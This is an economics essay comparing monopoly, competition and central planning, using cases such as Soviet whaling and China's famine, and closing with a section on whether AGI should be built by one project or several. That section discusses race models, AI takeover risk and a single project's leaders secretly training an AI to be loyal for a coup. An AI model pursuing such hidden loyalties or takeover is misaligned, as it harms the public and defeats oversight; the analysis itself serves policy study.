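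Joseph Schumpeter had already defended large firms in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), arguing that the hope of a temporary monopoly motivates innovation, that its profits pay for more research, and that the threat of a new product keeps even a monopolist alert. In the example, if a newcomer entered with an equally good service, the two would earn $711,000 each. The monopolist would lose $889,000, so it would pay more to keep the newcomer out than the newcomer would pay to enter. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist may therefore patent an invention first, and may then leave it unused. A fully secure monopolist faces no threat of entry, so it has only the weaker incentive that Arrow described.

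Philippe Aghion and four co-authors tried to reconcile the two views in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). Fiercer competition makes firms that are about equally advanced more eager to get ahead, but it reduces what a firm far behind would earn by catching up, so that firm may give up. Innovation should therefore be highest at a moderate level of competition. They found this inverted-U pattern in British patents from 1973 to 1994, using low profit margins as their measure of competition.

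The pattern has not held up everywhere. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers. Competition from Chinese imports seems to have increased patenting in Europe, according to Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen (2016), but David Autor and colleagues (2020) found that it reduced patenting in the United States.

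Studies of single industries help explain why the results differ. Mitsuru Igami (2017) examined why established makers of hard-disk drives were slower than newcomers to adopt a smaller format. He attributed at least 57 percent of the gap to their reluctance to compete with their own older products. But Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon (2011) estimated that Intel would have improved its processors 4.2 percent faster without its rival AMD. Computers last for years, so Intel had to improve its chips to persuade owners to replace their machines. Customers would still have been worse off without AMD, because prices would have been higher.

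The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly broken up in 1984, is closer to the case of one secure controller. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer (2022) found that telecommunications patents by American inventors rose by about a fifth after the breakup, mostly because of companies outside the old monopoly. Bell's laboratories had invented the transistor, so a monopoly can produce important ideas, but it may still prevent others from developing theirs.

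### How much slack cancels the gain

The fishery example shows how much inefficiency a sole owner can afford. If each boat costs $c$ thousand dollars a year, the owner's best fleet is $(100 - c)/2$ boats, and the rent is

$$\frac{(100 - c)^2}{4}$$

The owner loses its advantage over two competing fleets once its cost rises from 20 to about 24.6.

| Sole owner replaces | Rent the rivals kept | Break-even cost per boat | Increase in cost |
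|---|---|---|---|
| Two fleets | 1,422 | 24.6 | 23% |
| Three fleets | 1,200 | 30.7 | 54% |
| Nine fleets | 576 | 52 | 160% |
| Open access | 0 | 100 | 400% |

As in the ledger, only the slack that sole ownership adds counts as waste, and higher pay is a transfer. A productivity loss like the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found would hardly matter. The Canadian mines' 48 percent improvement suggests that they had once used about 48 percent more inputs than necessary. With that much extra cost, sole ownership would do worse than two fleets but still slightly better than three, and it would be far less wasteful than open access.

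Slack also reduces how much the owner can spend on winning and keeping control before two competing fleets would have been better. If its boats cost 10 percent more than they should, its rent is 1,521 and it can spend up to 99 a year on lobbying and guards. Without slack, the limit would be 178.

Neglect does its damage more slowly. Suppose the sole owner never improves, while competing fleets cut their cost per boat by 1 percent a year. Two fleets would keep more rent than the owner after about 28 years. Nine fleets would never catch up, because they would keep only 900 in rent even if their boats cost nothing. Boats under open access would never catch up either, because they keep no rent however low their costs fall. In this example, faster progress can therefore make up for mild competitive waste, but not for severe waste.

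### A controller of everything

A controller that owned everything and distributed goods directly would not gain by making a good scarce, because it would have no customers to overcharge and would be withholding the good from its own uses. How quickly it used up a finite resource would depend on its patience and needs, not on the price it could get. But restricted output could return if people still worked for the controller and bought from it. High prices would then discourage work and trade, much as the heavy taxes of Olson's ruler do.

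Slack is harder to escape, because a controller of everything would presumably still act through subordinates, who might want easier jobs or a larger share for themselves. Robe River's work rules changed because new owners took over, and the Great Lakes mines changed theirs because Brazilian ore was cheaper. In a world with one controller, no outsider could take over a badly run operation or undercut its prices, and there would be no second refinery nearby for comparison if the first used too many workers.

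Arrow's reason why a monopolist neglects improvements would mostly disappear if one controller ran everything. The internet provider undervalued a cheaper method because it served only half of the possible customers and could not collect all of their benefit. A controller of everything would receive the whole benefit and would have no separate profit to protect. It might still put off replacing old methods, as the managers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study put off closing old factories and opening new ones. If it turned down a good idea, there would be nobody outside its control to try it.

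## Why a single decision-maker can leave mistakes uncorrected

About a dozen publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book before Bloomsbury bought it. Their mistakes only delayed the book, because the next publisher was free to judge it differently. In a country with one publisher, the first rejection would have been final, and nobody would have found out that it was a mistake.

Rivals can make fewer lasting mistakes than a sole controller even if their judgement is no better. Each only needs money that the others don't control, so that it can act when it disagrees. The planned economies of the twentieth century largely removed this freedom. Economists were already arguing in 1920 about whether planning could work.

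### Whether a planner can know enough

Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* traces the argument to Vienna after the First World War. The economist Otto Neurath thought the war had shown that a government could plan a complex economy, and that money would become unnecessary. His colleague Ludwig von Mises strongly disagreed.

Mises objected that if the state owns all machines, land and raw materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Suppose a planner can build a railway through a mountain or around it. The tunnel takes more steel and the longer route takes more labour. Engineers can count the tonnes and hours, but they can't tell which route is less wasteful without knowing what else the steel and labour could have produced. A private company can compare the routes in money, because other buyers' bids have already set a price for steel.

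In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set prices itself. In Lange's version, the board would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left unsold. Managers of state factories would take these prices as given and choose the cheapest way to produce. The board would then correct its mistakes by trial and error, much as a market does.

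Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planning board could never gather the facts it needed. Much useful knowledge, such as which cargo ship is leaving half empty, is local and soon out of date. People who have it can act on it immediately, but it may be worthless by the time they have reported it to the board. Prices let them coordinate without such reports. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it without having to know why.

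Lange's board would also miss some mistakes entirely. It would notice a shortage of shoes because people would queue for them, but nobody queues for a product that doesn't exist yet. An entrepreneur who believes in a new product can make some and see whether it sells in a market, but under planning she first has to persuade the board.

### Failing projects that nobody stops

A controller may recognize a mistake and still keep paying for it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state firms in socialist countries hardly ever went bankrupt. If a firm lost money, the state gave it a subsidy, a tax break or a cheap loan. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. A firm faces a hard one when it must cover its own costs or close. He and Ágnes Matits studied the accounts of Hungarian state firms and found that the government took so much from successful firms and gave so much to unsuccessful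 ones that what a firm earned had little to do with what it kept. Managers therefore had little reason to cut costs or drop bad investments.

Rescuing a failing project can be sensible for a funder who has already spent money on it. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 why a single funder finds it hard to refuse. Suppose a project costs $100 million to start. A good project returns $130 million after a year. A bad one returns nothing unless the funder puts in another $100 million, and then it also returns $130 million. The bad project loses $70 million overall, so nobody should start it. But after a year the first $100 million is gone, and spending the second $100 million brings in $130 million. The funder therefore pays, and managers who enjoy running projects keep proposing bad ones because they expect to be rescued.

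Now suppose the first lender has no money left and a second would have to finish the project. The first lender has less reason to supervise it closely, because much of the benefit would go to the second. If poorer supervision reduces the final return to $90 million, no second lender will pay, and managers who foresee this won't propose bad projects. The same refusal can also stop good projects that take a long time to pay off, which is a disadvantage of having many small lenders.

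Governments in market economies also rescue firms, as they did with banks in 2008, but they can let one of nine fishing companies fail because the other eight will still land fish. A government that depends on a single company has much less choice about whether to rescue it.

### Two screeners

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of organizing people who sometimes make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from one screener and then another. In what they call a polyarchy, it needs only one approval, because a project that one screener rejects can go to another. A government ministry usually works like a hierarchy, and a country with many publishers works like a polyarchy.

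Suppose two screeners judge projects independently, and each accepts a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If both must accept a project, 64 percent of good projects ($0.8^2$) and 9 percent of bad ones pass. If one acceptance is enough, a project fails only when both reject it, so 96 percent of good projects and 51 percent of bad ones pass.

The better arrangement depends on how much a bad project costs. This table shows the average gain, in millions of dollars, from considering one good project and one bad one, if the good one would gain $10 million.

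| Loss from the bad project | One screener | Both must accept | Either may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 7.4 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| $10 million | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| $50 million | −7.0 | 1.9 | −15.9 |

The two rules differ only when the screeners disagree, which happens for 32 percent of good projects and 42 percent of bad ones. With equal numbers of each, requiring both is therefore better once a bad project loses more than 0.32/0.42, or about 76 percent, of what a good one gains. If a share $s$ of all projects is good, and a screener accepts good ones with probability $g$ and bad ones with probability $b$, the condition becomes

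$$\frac{\text{loss}}{\text{gain}} > \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{g(1-g)}{b(1-b)}$$

If only one project in ten is good, requiring both is better even when a bad project loses just 9 percent of what a good one gains.

Central screening therefore suits projects whose failure would be disastrous, such as a new reactor design, which should probably have to satisfy everyone. Independent trial is better when failure would do little harm, as with a new restaurant, which needs only one willing investor. The cost of a bad project also depends on how soon someone stops it. If investors abandon a bad project after losing $3 million instead of $10 million, letting either screener accept yields 8.1, compared with 6.1 if both must accept. A soft budget makes independent trial less attractive because the bad projects it lets through keep losing money.

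These results assume that the screeners judge independently. If the second always copies the first, either rule passes the same 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones as a single screener. Extra layers of approval therefore add little in an organization that promotes people for agreeing with their boss.

A single decision-maker also concentrates risk. Suppose that anyone who manages a fishery has a 10 percent chance of choosing a method that ruins it. Ten fisheries will lose one on average, whether they have ten independent owners or one owner who uses the same method everywhere. But the single owner has a 10 percent chance of losing all ten, which would leave no healthy fishery to learn from. If one of ten independent owners ruins a fishery, any others using the same method can see the damage and switch.

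Sah and Stiglitz's *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986) similarly shows that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people have the power to appoint them. Olson's observation that dictatorships sometimes grow very fast, but only for a reign or two, fits this finding well.

### Soviet whaling

*Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) reports that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and hid about a third of the kills from the International Whaling Commission, which set catch limits. In the Antarctic seasons of 1959–60 and 1960–61, two fleets killed about 25,000 humpback whales. So few were left that whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand had to close.

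The Soviet Union had little use for the whales it killed. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* cites an estimate by Alfred Berzin, a scientist who sailed with the whaling fleets, that the Soviets used barely 30 percent of each whale while the Japanese used 90 percent. Crews stripped the blubber and often threw away the rest.

The cause was largely how planners measured success. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) explains that the fisheries ministry judged whaling, like fishing, by the total weight of the catch. This works fairly well for fish, since most of a fish becomes product. But it let whaling crews haul up a rotten carcass, measure it, throw it back whole and still get credit for its full weight.

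Whalers who met their target earned a bonus of 25 to 60 percent of their salary, and those who fell short risked demotion or dismissal. The target was often the previous year's catch, so they had to kill more whales each year to earn another bonus. After one fleet did well in the North Pacific in 1962, its target there nearly doubled, from 12,320 to 24,150 tons.

The people in charge of Soviet whaling had the facts, so Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge explains little of why they let it continue. Scientists on the ships kept accurate secret records and warned that whole populations were disappearing. When a young biologist, Yuri Mikhalev, and some colleagues complained, the authorities stopped his pay for eight months. *A Whale of a Deception* (Clapham and Ivashchenko 2009) reports that when the group finally met the fisheries minister, Aleksandr Ishkov, he offered to stop the whaling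 if they could tell him what would replace its products in the Five-Year Plan. Mikhalev said that their grandchildren would have no whales, and Ishkov replied that his grandchildren "aren't the ones who can remove me from my job".

The inspectors on board worked for the same ministry as the whalers and received the same bonuses. According to a 1967 inspection report, their main task was to help fulfil the plan and reduce violations. That season the fleet killed 132 right whales, a protected species, and the ministry issued a fine for one of them. The following year, Moscow criticized the same fleet's illegal catches in one telegram and, in another sent at the same time, suggested adding 12,000 tons to its target. When captains tried to avoid killing nursing females, they caught nothing for three days, and the fleet then went back to killing them.

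Mises's argument fits the case better, since nobody could easily tell whether Soviet whaling was worth doing. Two historians calculated that producing whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much as buying it. Ivashchenko and Clapham reject this comparison because it relies on falsified catches and foreign prices. Some internal reports described the big new fleets as profitable until the end of the 1960s, but the state had set the prices.

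In other countries, whaling companies had to cover their costs, and some sold their fleets as whales became scarce. The Soviet Union instead added five fleets between 1959 and 1963. Some of the blame belongs to open access, because other countries hunted the same whales. A state that owned all the whales would have had more reason to save some, but a minister worried about meeting that year's plan might still not have done so.

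Large-scale cheating ended after 1972, when the whaling commission put foreign observers on the ships, but some fleets still falsified their catch records. The observers on Soviet ships came from the Japanese whaling industry, which was buying Soviet whale meat, and crews sometimes kept them away from the deck by offering them food and vodka.

### China's famine

The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them villagers. No other famine in history has killed as many. China had collectivized its farms in the 1950s, and the government took part of each harvest to feed the cities, pay for imports and build up reserves. The grain harvest per person fell by about 15 percent in 1959, and many historians have blamed the deaths on that fall and on how much grain the government then took.

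*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) argues that a shortage of food overall could not have caused the famine on its own. After the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day. The paper estimates that 804 would have prevented mass deaths, given the number of children and old people. The food must therefore have been very unevenly distributed. Death rates were also higher in provinces that grew more food per person, a pattern found only in the famine years.

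Their explanation is that the government set each region's deliveries in advance from past harvests and could not easily change them. Suppose everyone needs 16 sacks of grain a year to survive. The government expects one region to harvest 50 sacks per person and another, with the same population, to harvest 30. It wants to leave everyone 25, so it orders 25 sacks per person from the first region and 5 from the second. Both harvests then fall a fifth short, to 40 and 24 sacks per person. If the government still collects what it ordered, the poorer region keeps 19 sacks per person and the richer one only 15. People starve in the region with the larger harvest, even though the grain left in the two regions averages 17 sacks per person, enough for everyone to survive.

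Meng and colleagues estimate that this rigid system accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. Because officials had often exaggerated harvests, the researchers also estimated harvests from weather and soil, and found the same pattern. Another study attributes about 16 percent of the deaths to radical local leaders who took more grain than other leaders did.

Lack of information mattered more here than in whaling. Communication was poor, political tensions made it worse, and provincial leaders who wanted promotion had reason to claim large harvests. But villagers knew they were running out of food and could do very little about it, because the government had banned private grain stores and private trade and stopped peasants from moving away.

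A single controller can correct a mistake, but in this case millions of people died first. Deaths peaked in the spring of 1960, and the government made no systematic response until that summer. Some of its measures let people look after themselves again by allowing households to store and cook their own food and grow sweet potatoes. Officials also sometimes ignored black-market trade. In 1961 the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves. It also reduced the share of the harvest it took, from almost 30 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965.

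Famines also happen in market economies. In Bengal in 1943, rural workers starved partly because they could not afford food from areas that had plenty. Still, more than 60 percent of twentieth-century famine deaths occurred in non-market economies. The economist Amartya Sen argues that India avoided famine on this scale after independence because it had elections and a free press, which China lacked. If he is right, the Chinese government's monopoly on political power did as much harm as its control of the economy.

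### Competition and criticism inside one organization

A central authority can try to recreate some of what it loses by testing a new fishing method in one of its ten fisheries before using it in the rest. China later did something like this with farming. In 1978 some villages in Anhui province violated national policy by dividing collective land among households, and provincial leaders let them continue. Harvests rose, and within about five years nearly the whole country had adopted the practice. Justin Lin estimated in 1992 that the change produced about half of the growth in Chinese crop output between 1978 and 1984.

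Yingyi Qian, Gérard Roland and Chenggang Xu argued in 2006 that China could test reforms in one province because each province had its own farms and a range of industries. The Soviet Union ran each industry through a national ministry, so a change in one place could disrupt factories that depended on it across the country. But a province in a centralized state can experiment only as long as the central government allows it. Villages in Anhui had already tried household farming in the early 1960s, until Mao stopped it.

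Internal competition also helps only if it rewards the right thing. Soviet whalers competed constantly under an official policy called "socialistic competition". On one ship, two teams of butchers competed to process more whales, and in three years their combined output rose from about 20 a day to as many as 48. The most successful fleet commander, Alexei Solyanik, even sent other Soviet fleets to grounds he had already emptied so that his own would catch the most. All the prizes were for killing more whales, so none of this competition could show that the country needed fewer.

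Committees can reduce errors without any competition. If three independent screeners with the same abilities as before decide by majority vote, 90 percent of good projects pass and only 22 percent of bad ones do. Both rates are better than a single screener's. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, also examine how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given that each extra evaluation uses resources.

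Auditors, like the committee's members, have to be independent. Solyanik's son served as a whaling inspector. By contrast, observers on Pacific groundfish boats reduced discarding. An audit is probably most useful when the auditor's pay doesn't depend on the results and the authority wants to hear about problems.

Soviet newspapers sometimes exposed abuses as well. In 1965 *Komsomolskaya Pravda* published a long article on how Solyanik mistreated his crews, and he lost his command. The article also effectively ended its author's career. The illegal whaling continued, and the press couldn't challenge the targets Solyanik had been meeting.

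### Whether AI changes the planning debate

Socialists have argued since the 1930s that better computers would make planning easier (Conversable Economist, *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?*, 2023). AI has made the argument much stronger. Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have "fundamentally changed the nature of the game", even if Hayek was right in his own time.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI can turn local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and can process far more data than a human manager. For example, a shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive what surplus stock was available, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from its sales data.

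They model a company with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a chain of cafés. Headquarters and the managers all put in effort that no contract can specify, and people try harder when they own what they work with. Let $\lambda$ be how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters controls all the cafés together. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the value of that effort that a manager could produce with her own café and no headquarters. Central ownership is certainly better if

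$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

If managers could produce a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the value of their effort by more than 60 percent. But this applies only if headquarters can obtain what the managers know. Otherwise, owning the cafés gives headquarters no advantage, and managers who own nothing have less reason to learn what their customers like. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect AI to lead to larger firms and less local independence, and the early evidence they find mostly supports this. They also warn that centralization may give people less reason to develop their own skills.

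Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some planning but thinks it works best inside a competitive market. People create much of the relevant knowledge only by trying things, so it isn't in the data beforehand. They may also lie to the planner or game its measures, and someone still has to choose the AI's goals. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, similarly argues that no AI can replace entrepreneurs who act on their own initiative.

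In 2026, the Financial Times imagined a super-AI with access to data on every transaction, which "would surely bury Hayek". The economist Saifedean Ammous answered, in a post shared by the Property and Freedom Society (2026), that Mises's problem would remain because without property rights there are no real profits and losses to calculate. The AI company Thinking Machines sided with Hayek, writing that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because people hold productive knowledge privately and it soon goes out of date (quoted by DBx, 2026, on the blog Cafe Hayek).

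Hayek's claim about what a planner can know looks weaker now than in 1945. An AI that read every sales record and sensor could run Lange's trial-and-error pricing far faster than any board. It might also discover things by running experiments, which would answer part of Zou's objection. In China, faster and more honest reporting on the 1959 harvest could have saved a great many people, if the government had used it. But Ishkov already knew what was happening to the whales, and a better forecast would not have changed what he was rewarded for.

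AI could also make errors more uniform. Suppose an AI screener accepts 98 percent of good projects and 5 percent of bad ones. It would easily beat both human screeners, whichever rule they used. But if every office relied on the same model, a second review would reach the same decision as the first, and every office would accept the same 5 percent of bad projects.

### Mistakes that competition leaves alone

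Competition corrects a mistake only when the mistake hurts the competitor that makes it. Clapham and Ivashchenko note that whaling nations other than the Soviet Union killed more than two million whales in the Southern Hemisphere during the twentieth century. Much of this whaling was legal, and private companies did a great deal of it for profit. They wasted less of each whale than the Soviets did, because waste cost them money. But a company that spared whales mostly left them for its rivals, so competition gave it no reason to stop.

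Overfishing in the example fishery can likewise persist for decades, even if all 80 boat owners know that 40 boats would be better. A sole owner can act on that knowledge. With any fleet from 27 to 53 boats, it keeps more rent than two competing fleets do, so its fleet can be about a third too small or too large, year after year, without losing that advantage.

Mistakes that destroy the resource leave far less room. Suppose bad management by the sole owner has a probability $h$ each year of wiping out the fish for good. At an interest rate of 5 percent, its expected rent is worth

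$$\frac{1600}{0.05 + h}$$

thousand dollars today. Two competing fleets that run no such risk would have rent worth 28,440. The sole owner does worse than they do once its risk exceeds about 0.6 percent a year. If it replaces nine fleets, whose rent is worth 11,520, it can run a risk of almost 9 percent. These limits assume that the rivals never wipe out the fish themselves, and fleets racing for a shrinking stock may be more likely to do so than a careless owner.

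## One AI project or several

In late 2026, several American and Chinese companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some people think a single project should control the field instead. The competing companies may each pay for the same research and rush their safety work, and one of them might gain power that nobody could take back. Merging the projects could ease one of these problems while making another worse.

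### Spending early and spending twice

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year total $720 to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). With five more large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, the total for 2026 is about $957 billion. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that analysts at TrendForce expect these nine companies to spend 60 percent more in 2027.

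Much of this spending isn't duplication, because many data centres serve different customers. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) found strong demand for AI in the companies' latest results. Spending is wasteful when rivals each train much the same model, or build too early because they fear losing customers.

Building early can be expensive because the same AI performance will soon cost much less. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Older estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

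Suppose a service costs $13 million to run this year and $1 million next year, and customers would value this year's service at $8 million. A sole owner would wait. A company with rivals may start now to win the customers first, which wastes $5 million, much as settlers on the American frontier wasted money by farming too early. But part of the fall in cost comes from research that companies do to undercut one another, and a sole owner that did less of it would have to wait longer.

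Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models a research race in which firms invest to be first to an invention and the winner takes the whole reward. A firm that speeds up will sometimes win only because it beats a rival that was about to succeed. The firm gains the reward, but society gets the invention only slightly sooner. Firms therefore spend more than a planner would want, and too many may join the race. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz added in 1980 that an industry can spend too much on research in total and still make too little progress, because firms duplicate each other's work.

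Suppose each laboratory that attempts an invention worth $100 million spends $10 million and has an even chance of success, independent of the others. The first laboratory adds $50 million of expected value. The second adds $25 million, because half the time the first would have succeeded anyway. The third adds $12.5 million and the fourth $6.25 million, which is less than it costs, so three laboratories are best. But if the successful ones share the $100 million, nine will enter, because each can still expect about $11 million. Nine laboratories yield an average net benefit of $9.8 million, compared with $57.5 million for three and $40 million for one. A single controller would therefore do best by funding three independent attempts, and would give up almost a third of the possible net benefit if it funded only one.

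The example gives the opposite result when inventors keep little of the value they create. If rivals copy the invention so fast that successful laboratories earn only a quarter of its value, a second laboratory would not cover its costs, so only one enters. Exactly three enter if inventors keep about 34 to 43 percent of the value.

Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen measured both effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). They followed American companies from 1981 to 2001 and recorded how similar their patents were and how much their markets overlapped. A company tended to benefit from research by others with similar technology and to be hurt by research by others with the same customers. The benefit was clearly larger. They estimated that research earned a return of about 55 percent for society and 21 percent for the company that paid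 for it, so companies were doing too little research.

Knowledge of AI also spreads quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best models that people can download and run on a home graphics card are a year or less behind the most capable ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at two to three months. When ideas spread this fast, a merger would probably cut useful research along with duplicated work.

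Bloom and his co-authors studied ordinary industries, though, where nobody expected the winner to dominate permanently. A company that hopes to do so may overspend no matter how quickly rivals copy its current products. Anthropic, a leading American developer, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Some of that spending serves paying customers, and nobody has published an estimate of how much one merged developer would save, so duplicated spending alone is a weak argument for a single project.

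### Speed against safety

Hurried safety work could do far more damage than duplicated research, because a dangerous system would harm people everywhere. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and extra teams or more hostility between them can increase the danger. Better knowledge of one another's progress can also increase it, although *Information Hazards in AI Races* later found that such knowledge has an opposite effect as well.

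*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects the speed and safety of AGI development. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to cause a disaster but delays it. A sole firm that slows down still wins, only later, but a firm with rivals may lose the race to one of them, along with any say in how safe the winning system is. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms therefore shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

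An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Winning safely is worth 1 to a firm, and a disaster costs every firm 2, whoever causes it. The chance that the winner's AGI causes a disaster equals the share of its budget that it spent on speed. If all firms put everything into speed, AGI would arrive in a year on average, and the interest rate is 5 percent. When $n$ equal firms compete and the chance of disaster is $p$, the arrival of AGI is worth

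$$\frac{1-p}{n} - 2p$$

to each of them. A firm has only one chance in $n$ of winning the prize, but it bears its full loss in any disaster.

| Firms | Chance of disaster | Average years until AGI | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.8% | 11.3 | 0.73 |
| Two | 15.1% | 6.6 | 0.12 |
| Three | 17.7% | 5.6 | −0.08 |
| Five | 19.8% | 5.0 | −0.24 |

With three or more firms, each would prefer that nobody ever built AGI. They race anyway, because a firm that dropped out would still face the danger from the others but have no chance of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors show that this happens above a critical number of firms. Dziuda explains the firms' reasoning in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026): "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

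This may be why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation but keep building it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. If a disaster is equally likely whoever launches first, the danger doesn't affect a company's choice between launching first and letting a rival do so. Even a much worse catastrophe would then do nothing to slow the race. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the danger still has some effect on that choice because each firm decides how safe its own system will be.

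Whether extra money makes firms safer also depends on the critical number. In the example, doubling every firm's budget lowers the chance of disaster from 15.1 to 14.8 percent when there are two firms, but raises it from 19.8 to 20.3 percent when there are five. Two firms both want AGI soon, and richer firms can get it soon while cutting safety less. Five firms would rather delay AGI, but one firm's restraint delays it less when its rivals are richer. A government that limits computing power could therefore make a small industry more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The Harris article also favours a cautious public project, which could lead private firms to slow down. It says a firm's own promise to slow down can have the same effect if rivals believe it.

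In the example, merging five firms into three lowers the chance of disaster by about 2 percentage points, while merging the last two into one lowers it by 6. As in a contest for a fixed prize, much of the benefit comes from ending the race. But the single firm takes 11 years to reach AGI instead of five, and the delay harms anyone whom AGI could have cured in the meantime. The example also assumes that spending more on safety reduces the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of ability before more capable ones arrive, and a bigger safety budget might not make up for the lost time.

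Fudenberg and Koh look at a different decision, when to stop developing a technology that may become more dangerous as it advances. A firm continues as long as the percentage increase in its profits from the next step exceeds the percentage chance that the step causes a disaster. Suppose another month of work would raise a monopolist's profits by 1 percent, but a competitor's by 3 percent because the competitor also takes customers from its rival. The monopolist stops once the risk reaches 1 percent a month. The competitors may continue until it reaches 3 percent, even if each sees immediately when the other stops. If each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, they may never stop.

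A monopolist may still take too much risk. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) work out in *AI Safety and Competition* what would lead a sole developer to release AI at the right time for society. If customers gain twice as much from the product as the developer earns, the developer has the right incentive when it must pay for a third of any harm. A company worth $100 billion could pay for only a tenth of a trillion-dollar disaster, so it would release its product too readily.

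Competition can also lead firms to wait. Choi and colleagues find that a firm may hold back and let a rival test the market first, so sometimes too few firms release their products early. A rush is more likely when being first is very valuable and the rivals' systems tend to share the same flaws.

### One Western project

The most detailed comparison of one AI project with several is probably *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* from Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. In it, Davidson and Hadshar ask what would happen if the US government merged all the Western AGI projects or shut down all but the leader.

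With a single AI project, Western companies would have much less reason to race, though teams inside the project might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit may be smaller than it seems, because governments could regulate several companies instead. Companies also sometimes compete to look safer, for example by publishing safety research or examining one another's systems for faults. A reader replied that he had seen no such competition, and that companies had shared little safety research that was useful for products.

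Davidson and Hadshar worry most about how much power a single project would have. Companies that compete for customers have to sell their best systems widely, while a sole project could keep them for itself. Restricting output in this way would be unusually harmful, since people without access would lose political influence as well as a useful product. The project would also work closely with the president. If its leaders secretly trained the AI to be loyal to them, fewer outside experts could discover it, and a coup would be easier. The government could build in safeguards, such as letting other companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such a powerful project would have to respect them.

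A single AI project could be more or less secure than several. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, has the model. A single project would have fewer computer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection, but it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would probably attack it sooner and harder.

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though they stress how uncertain they are. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 percent, and someone who thinks it is much higher could reasonably disagree with them about a merger. Suppose a merger would lower the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 7 percent but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2 to 6 percent. The merger would then be worth it only if a dictatorship would destroy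 less than three-quarters as much of what people value as a takeover would.

The same reader compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn that holds some dangerous AIs. If each project has an independent 10 percent chance of producing one, five projects have a 41 percent chance of producing at least one. He thought one could be enough to destroy humanity, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. Davidson answered that one careful company might also be enough to prevent this, if it found a way to make AI safe and shared it, or proved to the others that their methods were dangerous. He expected this benefit to outweigh the added risk for the next few years, but thought the balance could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable methods to their competitors.

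Both arguments lose force if the companies' systems are very similar. Five projects that share a flaw are more like one independent attempt than five, so closing four of them would only slightly reduce the danger and the chance of success.

### A sharper race between countries

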